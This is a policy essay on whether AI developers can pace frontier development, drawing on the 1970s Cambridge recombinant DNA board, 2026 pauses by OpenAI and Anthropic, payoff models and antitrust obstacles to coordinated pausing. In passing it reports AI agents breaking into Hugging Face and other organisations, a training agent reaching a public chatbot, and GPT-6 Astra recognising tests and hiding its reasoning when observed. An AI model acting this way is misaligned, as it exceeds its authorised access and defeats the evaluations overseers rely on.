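On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for this research. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also decided to create a review board.

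James Sullivan, the city manager, wrote to the council to explain how he chose the board's members (City of Cambridge (1976)). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutrals, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of biologists, because they were the ones who disagreed, and he thought it would be very hard to find any without a settled view. He instead approached residents with different backgrounds. The eight people in his letter included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a nurse and a specialist in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner chaired the board. Several members had medical knowledge, but none of them did the research in question.

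They could hire scientific consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory designs. By January 1977 they had heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February the council, including its leading opponent, Alfred Vellucci, voted unanimously to make almost all of their recommendations law.

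According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's additions included specific safety training for workers and a rule that each university's oversight committee for the research have laboratory technicians as well as scientists. Both are sensible additions for people thinking about everyone in the building.

George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work in The Harvard Crimson. Their praise is good evidence that ordinary citizens can master a technical dispute well enough to earn the respect of both sides. The case is weaker evidence that citizens judge risk better than scientists do, because the board's conclusions were close to the NIH's original position. No one can tell whether the board would have caught a serious danger, since the disasters people feared from recombinant DNA never happened. The board's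 clearest achievement was to turn a 5–4 split into a decision that the losing side accepted.

Its authority also applied only within Cambridge. Universities elsewhere could continue under the NIH rules alone, so Cambridge took a small risk that its researchers would fall behind. A country that paused AI training while its citizens deliberated would take a much larger competitive risk.

### Asking the public about AI

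AI companies have tried some public deliberation, though mostly about how their products should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals on Polis, an online platform. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with its own. It then trained a small model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in a standard test and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics.

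This shows that a company can put public opinion into a working system without making it worse. But participants voted on short statements without discussing them face to face, so the process was closer to an unusually open survey than to what happened in Cambridge. Anthropic also chose the question and did the training, and nobody asked participants whether the company should build a more capable model.

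A deliberative poll comes closer to the Cambridge board. Its organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey to see whose opinions have changed. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one for Meta in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It too was about how chatbots should treat their users. The same method could also cover how fast to develop AI. Changes in opinion would be particularly informative there, because most people have had little reason to think about the question.

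### What the public says about pace

In an ordinary opinion survey in 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. About 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. But in the same survey, about four in five said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician could therefore cite the survey to support either pacing or racing. People who hold both views may not have considered what they would give up if the two conflicted, and deliberation is supposed to bring this out.

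In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The statement is unusual in requiring public consent as well as safety, but it includes no method for measuring that consent.

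The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent said developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology after enough testing. "Proven" is also a very high standard, and some people would want fast development or no regulation, but not both. Since the institute was campaigning for a ban, it had an interest in how the options were worded. But Gallup, which wasn't campaigning for one, also found few people who put speed first. Companies can't plausibly claim that the American public is asking them to hurry, though these surveys don't show how long a delay people would accept, or what they would want if China didn't slow down.

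### Months of talk and months of progress

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, about three months later. The earlier cases took from days to years.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the Franck Report to the Interim Committee's decision, 1945 | 10 days |
| Breit's censorship of fission papers, 1940 | A few weeks |
| From Szilard's first letter to Joliot's final refusal, 1939 | 9 weeks |
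| From the first Cambridge hearing to a city law, 1976–77 | About 7 months |
| From the recombinant DNA moratorium to the NIH guidelines, 1974–76 | 23 months |

The quick processes involved a few people and no members of the public. At the pace of late 2026, OpenAI could release two new models in the time Cambridge's process took and seven in the time the NIH's took. Biologists could take so long because they had stopped the experiments that worried them most before debating the rules.

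These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often deliberation works. People remember the physicists because the bomb worked, and Asilomar because the scientists agreed and no disaster followed. They are less likely to remember a committee that deliberated until its subject was out of date, or to know about a secret that scientists kept successfully. The outcomes also had many other causes. A world war helped Breit, and a single powerful funder helped the biologists. So the cases show that deliberation can work, as Cambridge does for citizens reviewing technical research, but not that it is likely to work for AI.

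Deliberation could nevertheless be much faster than the table suggests. The Cambridge board spent about 100 hours on testimony and discussion, which is less than three weeks of full-time work. A similar panel could fit that into Anthropic's six-week delay at about 17 hours a week, although its members would need extra time to read and the developer would have to show them what it knew. In 1976 the city took about a month to find members for the board, but it didn't have to start from nothing again because it then authorised a permanent citizens' committee to oversee the research. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the original board advising the new committee that December. A standing panel on AI could likewise learn the subject before a developer asked it to judge a particular model.

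## What happens when one developer holds back alone?

A developer can slow down without waiting for a panel of citizens or anyone else. But in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one company would achieve little. Such a pause would change "who the front-runner is", but it wouldn't create the wider deliberation that is missing. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

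The first half of this claim is plausible when rivals are close behind. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

Critics mostly attacked the second half. They argued that politicians and other researchers take a company's warnings more seriously when it gives up revenue to act on them. Their main example was Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic chose not to offer to the public in the spring of 2026. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. A pause might also attract safety-minded researchers to the company, or drive ambitious ones away. A pause would also leave followers with less to copy, which could slow those that rely on distillation.

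People who agreed with Anthropic replied that a company can make such a dramatic gesture only once. If nobody followed, it would have given up its position for nothing, so they thought it should wait until more researchers elsewhere were worried. They also thought that Mythos had impressed governments because the danger was specific and easy to understand, and that a pause that was based on a vaguer fear and achieved little would be less convincing.

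Outsiders can observe only some of these effects.

| Possible effect | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer takes the lead | Scores of released models | Unreleased models |
| Rivals slow down or speed up | Release dates and announced delays | What the rivals would have done otherwise |
| Politicians take the risk more seriously | Statements, hearings, new agencies | Whether the pause caused them |
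| Researchers change employers | Prominent moves | Rejected job offers |
| Followers have less to copy | How far behind they are months later | How much they had been copying |
| Safety work gets more time | Finished work that outsiders may inspect | Whether it would have happened anyway |

The effect on copying also depends on what the developer stops. Followers learn from models they can use, so withholding a finished model affects them immediately, while delaying the training of a new model affects them only from the time that model would have been released. In either case, followers can copy another developer if several are tied for the lead.

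### The record

Developers have held back in quite different ways, and for different lengths of time.

| Case | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Fear of fake news and spam | Publication of the full model | Nine months |
| Mythos models (Anthropic, 2026) | Skill at finding security holes | General release | About four months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Some training | Two weeks, longer for one large run |
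| Anthropic, August 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Some training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Further incidents | Training and testing of its most capable models | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Researchers' objections | Release | Successor came out within about seven weeks |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

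GPT-2 was the first well-known case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it had built a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay probably cost OpenAI little money, because it had no product to sell. Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. By August two computer scientists had trained and published their own version at about the same size as the full model, so OpenAI's decision kept such a model from the public for about six months. OpenAI continued its research and announced the far larger GPT-3 the following year.

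### Promises with a way out

By 2023 developers had begun to write down in advance when they would hold back. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first responsible scaling policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Such policies soon included exceptions that depended on rivals' actions. A footnote in a later version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm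 that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework makes its adoption of some protections depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards at one company prevent little harm if customers can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. But when several companies have such clauses, the least careful one can lower everybody's standards. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of dropping a safeguard in a given year for its own reasons. The chance that at least one drops it is 41 per cent, and the others may then relax theirs. OpenAI's conditions would limit this decline, because each company would have to stay somewhat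 stricter than the first one to relax its safeguards, but they wouldn't prevent it. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met them.

By contrast, OpenAI has also promised, in its 2018 charter, that if a careful project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. It has never publicly invoked this promise, though Anthropic is at least a candidate. Any company that considers itself the most careful will find it hard to decide that a rival qualifies.

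Anthropic had weakened one of its promises before 2026. In 2023 it had said it would define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), including the warning signs to test for, by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy gave only general thresholds for ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

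On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. In the new text, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others trained and released poorly protected models, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay a dangerous system while the company had a significant lead, but it could resume once it lost that lead.

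This is the counterfactual argument written into company policy, and it has the same weakness. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the lead would rarely justify a longer delay than that, however dangerous the system was. A promise to stop regardless of the lead would be hard to keep, but that is also why rivals and governments would learn something from it. Still, the old promise was never much of a guarantee, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time and has since done so.

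### Keeping Mythos from the public

Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models had more visible results. Partners with early access used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in important software. Within weeks they had found more than ten thousand serious ones, according to Anthropic, and the difficulty became fixing them fast enough. This was a concrete benefit of waiting, since attackers could have used the same model to find those weaknesses.

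Amodei estimated the loss from holding back as a large part of a several-month lead. Rivals partly followed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to do this, since its models were getting better at hacking.

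Critics objected that Anthropic alone had decided which companies to trust, and that many of those companies were potential large customers. Anthropic also kept using the model itself. In March it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but the model was still helping to develop its successors. Anthropic was holding back from selling a dangerous capability without slowing the race to build more capable systems.

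The US government imposed some of the limits on Anthropic's models. In June, according to CFR, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. Someone counting restricted models could easily mistake such a restriction for voluntary restraint.

### Pauses after the break-ins

The summer's pauses followed accidents. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training after finding that Claude had broken into three organisations. It also moved teams to security work, and they could return to their old jobs only after meeting set security criteria. Criteria are a better way to end a pause than a fixed date, because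 the work has to be finished first.

For a few weeks, AI companies seemed to be slowing down together. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier looked "sort of paused". He compared it to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in September.

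Later that month OpenAI stopped again, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, links the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

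OpenAI later said that this pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit). The pause may well have hurt OpenAI's competitive position, but the harm is hard to find in the public rankings. OpenAI tied for first on Epoch AI's index in both late October and late November. It might have been clearly ahead without the pause, but nobody outside the company can check.

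The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra didn't hold OpenAI back for long either. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by 19 November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The halt served its purpose if OpenAI used those seven weeks to fix the behaviour that worried its researchers, but the release date alone doesn't show whether it did. If OpenAI released much the same model under a new version number, the halt achieved very little.

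### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is the best test of voluntary restraint, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. It covered several measures, which some news reports conflated. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but the six-week delay applied to pretraining. The suspension of general releases and the limit on internal use of one model were separate measures, and the suspension had no end date.

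The company is using the time partly to protect its models from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Amodei said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number doesn't show how many of them mattered.

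The exemptions make the delay smaller than it sounds. Amodei admits that Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it (UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*). The 14-day wait before a new model may help with research doesn't apply to safety work, which in practice overlaps with other research. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its training data and environments to make models better aligned, and the same improvements could easily make them more capable.

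The 14-day wait is also short. If a new frontier model arrived every three months, the wait would take up about 15 per cent of each cycle, and the developer could keep using older models for research in the meantime. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the voluntary rule is only a start even by his own standard.

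If Anthropic's work as a whole had doubled in speed in a year, as METR estimated for its models' progress on well-specified tasks, and the company then stopped entirely for six weeks, it would still get through about 77 per cent more than in the year before. A six-week delay would therefore offset less than a quarter of the assumed speed-up, even if all work stopped, and Anthropic hasn't stopped entirely.

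On the other hand, Anthropic did more than its own policy seems to require. By public measures it was tied with OpenAI in late November, so it had no clear lead to give up. It had also said in June that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same, and they hadn't. The delay is therefore some evidence that a company may still pause after dropping a promise to do so. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a delay would put it well behind.

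Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", but the Associated Press reported that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. UA.News notes that a broker also recommended the shares that day and that they joined a widely followed stock index, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. The same article cites a Yahoo Finance warning that the effects could appear in the second half of 2027 if the delay runs past January.

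### What the others did meanwhile

Google is the clearest case of a developer that carried on without waiting for OpenAI. It released its four Gemini 4 models while OpenAI was recovering from its September pause. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents (Freedom Bunker). Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the development Amodei most wants to slow. Google would probably have released these models anyway, so their timing doesn't prove that it exploited OpenAI's pause.

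All these releases came before Anthropic announced its delay. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing common standards, but it announced no new delay of its own. Training takes months, so any change in rivals' plans wouldn't have been visible by early December.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said that people must never accept handing society over to AI. Neither statement commits a company to delay training. xAI and the Chinese developers don't seem to have announced delays comparable to Anthropic's. But by late November, estimates of how far the Chinese developers lagged didn't show any gain from the American pauses.

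The field as a whole didn't visibly slow down. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote on 20 November that fears of an imminent catastrophe were higher than ever because of evidence that AI was speeding up development at Anthropic and, less dramatically, at OpenAI. The two companies that had talked most about pacing and had paused most were also reporting that their work was accelerating.

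### Insiders who try to stop their own company

A board or a group of employees can also try to hold a company back against its leaders' wishes. The best-known attempt was at OpenAI, where a nonprofit's board controlled the business and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

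Almost nobody with power over the company's future accepted this. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

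There is little evidence that this was a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI, though people often describe it that way. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and hadn't acted over product safety or the pace of development. The episode is better evidence of the limits of a board's power. The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but the staff could take their knowledge to a rich company that was ready to hire them. Many employees also expected to make money from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

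The directors might have done better if they had explained themselves. When insiders take an extraordinary step, other people need evidence they can assess. Evidence of a dangerous capability may itself be dangerous to publish, but directors could still show it to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

OpenAI's researchers had more success in September 2026, when they objected to GPT-6.1 Astra and the company halted its release. They were objecting to one product and could demonstrate its unauthorised behaviour. They didn't threaten Altman's position or ask the company to stop altogether. The break-in at Hugging Face had already shown what ignoring such behaviour could lead to. Staff objections may therefore work best on narrow questions, soon after something has gone wrong.

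Jacob Coxon took the other course that month and resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards self-improving superintelligence, according to UA.News. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and employees of several developers signed an open letter in favour of slowing down. Coxon may have contributed to this, as may the break-ins, which had been in the news since July.

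Someone who resigns can speak freely, and people may believe them more readily because they have given up a valuable job. But they lose access to new information and their say in the next decision, and the remaining staff will on average be less worried. Resigning therefore makes most sense for a person whose objections the company has already ignored, or who knows something outsiders urgently need to hear. A researcher who can still get a release halted probably does more good by staying.

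### Did restraint spread?

Some practices spread between companies, such as giving powerful models to selected partners first, but pauses mostly didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in August, but each had just learned that its own systems had broken into other organisations, so similar accidents explain the pauses better than imitation does. Developers did copy each other's language, as more of them began to talk about pacing. Axios observed in September that the companies were taking precautions, "but neither is stopping".

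There is little sign that rivals exploited the 2026 pauses either, and no pause clearly gave another company a lasting lead. But the pauses were short and partial, so they hardly test Anthropic's prediction that a full pause would change which company leads. They also don't show that a developer could stop for a year without being overtaken.

The politics did change in the second half of 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House of Representatives, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority if his party won a majority, which it did in November after an election partly about AI (Johnson). The critics of Anthropic's June claim had expected restraint to produce this kind of response. But the summer's break-ins and many voters' anger about data centres and the influence of Silicon Valley are likelier causes than any company's pause.

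Anthropic's motives have drawn suspicion since June. Fortune (2026) and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that it was preparing to go public when it called for an industry-wide pause. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, said they "want people to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take" (Outlook Business). Anthropic's later delay counts against the strongest version of this suspicion, though it was much more limited than the pause discussed in June. The delay also came 11 days after the share sale, which had raised about $81 billion, so the company could easily afford to wait.

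Slowing down can also be good business. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that each more capable model costs much more to build, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the companies race less (UA.News). A company whose agents have broken into another firm has legal reasons to stop and find out why, and a model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell. These motives could explain most of the pauses between July and September, even if the companies had no concern for humanity.

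They explain the November delay less well, since there was no accident to investigate. But a voluntary delay also improved Anthropic's reputation just as Amodei was asking Congress to adopt his proposals. The safe choice was also the self-interested one in nearly every case, so we can't tell from the record which motive mattered more. Anthropic's motives would be clearer if it reached January with its safety work unfinished and a rival clearly ahead, and still chose to wait.

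## How can separate decisions become a joint one?

A developer that waits alone can only hope that its rivals follow. It could instead make a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down if the others do. Anthropic came close to making one in June, when it said it expected to pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Whether such a promise works depends largely on what each side would gain by breaking it.

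### When "if you do" works

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or race. Each gets 4 if both pace and 2 if both race. A developer that paces while the other races gets 0.

Suppose also that racing while the other paces is worth 3 to a developer, because it wins customers but makes an accident more likely. A developer that thinks the other will pace with probability p can expect 4p from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Pacing is better if p is above two-thirds. Neither developer gains by racing if the other paces, so a promise to pace works if it makes each confident enough that the other will too. One of them could even pace first, since the other would then get 4 by pacing and 3 by racing.

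If the payoff for racing against a pacer is 5 instead, the expected payoff from racing is 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pacing, however likely the other developer is to pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone is useless in it because each developer would do better to break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

Two developers may also disagree about which game they are in. A developer that fears a catastrophe might value racing alone at 3, while one that dismisses the danger might value it at 5. The second will always race, so the first will race too if it knows this.

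Conditional promises have another weakness, even in the friendlier game. If two developers each promise to slow down if the other does, both can keep their word by racing forever, so somebody has to decide when they start slowing down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

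It is also harder to be confident about several rivals than about one. Suppose five developers are in the friendlier game, and pacing is worthwhile only if all of them do it. If each of the other four is 90 per cent likely to pace, the chance that all four do is just under two-thirds. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead gives a similar explanation for this, that no developer could be confident the others would pause.

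### Checks and penalties

Verification helps because a developer that catches its rival racing can start racing again. Suppose racing against a pacer is worth 5, pacing against a racer is worth 0, and each developer gets 2 if both race. If the pacer has a 50% chance of finding out before the racer gains anything, and then races too, racing against a pacer is worth 3.5 on average and pacing against a racer is worth 1. Penalties, by contrast, make racing less attractive whatever the other developer does.

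| Arrangement | Racing against a pacer | Both racing | Pacing against a racer | Pacing is best if the chance that the other paces is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize, no checks | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Large prize, no checks | 5 | 2 | 0 | Never best |
| Large prize, 50% chance of catching a cheat in time | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Large prize, 80% chance | 2.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 22% |
| Large prize, certain penalty of 1.5 for racing | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
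| Large prize, certain penalty of 2.5 for racing | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Always best |

So verification needs to be quick, but it needn't be perfect. If the payoffs build up evenly over a six-month pact, a developer that races from the start gains only if it goes undetected for more than four months. A developer that starts cheating near the end risks less, because its rival has little time to respond. A pact that ends when the safety work is finished is therefore more stable than one with a fixed end date.

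A law can add penalties that a voluntary pact lacks, and it binds all developers in its jurisdiction, including those that never agreed to a pact. It can also let a regulator block a training run, so that racing is no longer an option.

### What is on offer

By December 2026, people had proposed or begun several ways of deciding jointly, but few had both an independent check and a penalty.

| Instrument | Who decides | Who checks | What happens to a defector | Status in December 2026 |
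|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter promise (2018) | OpenAI | Nobody | Bad publicity | Never publicly invoked |
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Developers, a shared auditor or the law, depending on the version | Developers or outside evaluators | Anything from bad publicity to fines | Academic proposal |
| Employees' letter (July 2026) | Governments | Not specified | Not specified | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
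| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Each company | Outside experts inside the company | Evaluators can publish what they find | Working at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Each company | Its own staff, board and outside auditor | No legal penalty | Signed by six companies |
| Amodei's five principles (November 2026) | Congress, then a federal agency | Government or licensed evaluators | The agency can block training or release | Outline for a law |
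| OpenAI's capability thresholds (November 2026) | Not settled | Not settled | Not specified | Proposal without a first threshold |

OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful project gets close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. This is the oldest and most generous promise of its kind. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to separate agreements. If every developer made this promise and kept it, the race would end before its last stage, because the followers would join the leader.

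But the promise applies only when another project is ahead. If two companies are tied, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in late November, each could sincerely wait for the other to offer help.

### Pausing when a test fails

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way to settle the trigger in advance. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside evaluator tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping to make biological weapons.
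2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and delays any planned runs. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and holds back related research papers.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from the developer, a public announcement or an auditor they share. They then pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
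5. Everyone resumes work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers should find this scheme easier to join than a general moratorium, because they would stop only for a specific reason. A moratorium stops everyone at once, whether or not anyone has found a danger. Under this scheme, each developer also knows beforehand what would make the others stop, so nobody has to stop first and trust the others to follow.

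Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme for pausing AI development. In the mildest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause and faces only public pressure to comply. In the second, developers sign an agreement. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest backing the voluntary versions with a whistleblower programme, or with an outside body that could read documents and interview employees. Developers could also inspect each other, but a survey they cite found little support for this.

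They leave open what counts as failing and which models count as similar, and both are hard to settle. A low threshold for failure would stop the industry constantly, while a high one could let a dangerous model through. A rival will also tend to think its own model is different from the one that failed.

The tests have become less reliable since 2023. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, evaluators found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading it. The evaluators told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A scheme that pauses only after a failed test would probably have allowed the release too, because the result was inconclusive. A stricter scheme would make the developer show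 that the model was safe enough before continuing.

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training, but they shared no trigger for pausing and no condition for resuming. Both companies took the second step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a developer pauses its own work, but no developer took the third, which is to pause when another developer finds dangerous capabilities in its model.

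### Why a joint pause might be illegal

American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the third step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification, and the standard example is an agreement to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause has this form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

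The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A signed pact among developers carries the most. A shared auditor is easier to defend because each company contracts only with the auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. A legal requirement removes most of the risk because companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

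The features that make cooperation work in the game also make it legally risky, because notifying rivals, checking on them and punishing defectors all help to prove that the companies had an agreement.

A court might not accept safety as a justification for an agreement between companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be kinder to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who needn't follow a lenient federal policy.

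In September Amodei suggested that governments provide limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety (NDTV Profit's account of his first essay). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would welcome clearer guidance but thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. In June he saw no sign that one was coming. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

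### Asking for the tools

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

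The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz considers this a strength, because people who disagree about when to slow down, or whether it will ever be necessary, could all sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easy because neither had to give anything up. Still, the letter may have done some good even before anyone builds the tools for a slowdown. If a developer learns that many of its rival's staff want to be able to slow down, it has more reason to think the rival would cooperate.

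Embedded evaluators are the nearest thing to such a tool so far. Amodei calls them "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but an agreement on pace would mostly concern training runs and internal research, which outsiders can't see. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. According to NDTV Profit, they would have access to the company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

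Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* notes that evaluators have already published reports on the company. This makes Anthropic's promises easier to believe, but Anthropic learns nothing from it about its rivals. If OpenAI carries out its matching promise, that would be more useful than another report on Anthropic.

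ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust", which is a problem if every frontier company needs a permanent team of outsiders to do this work.

### The White House accord

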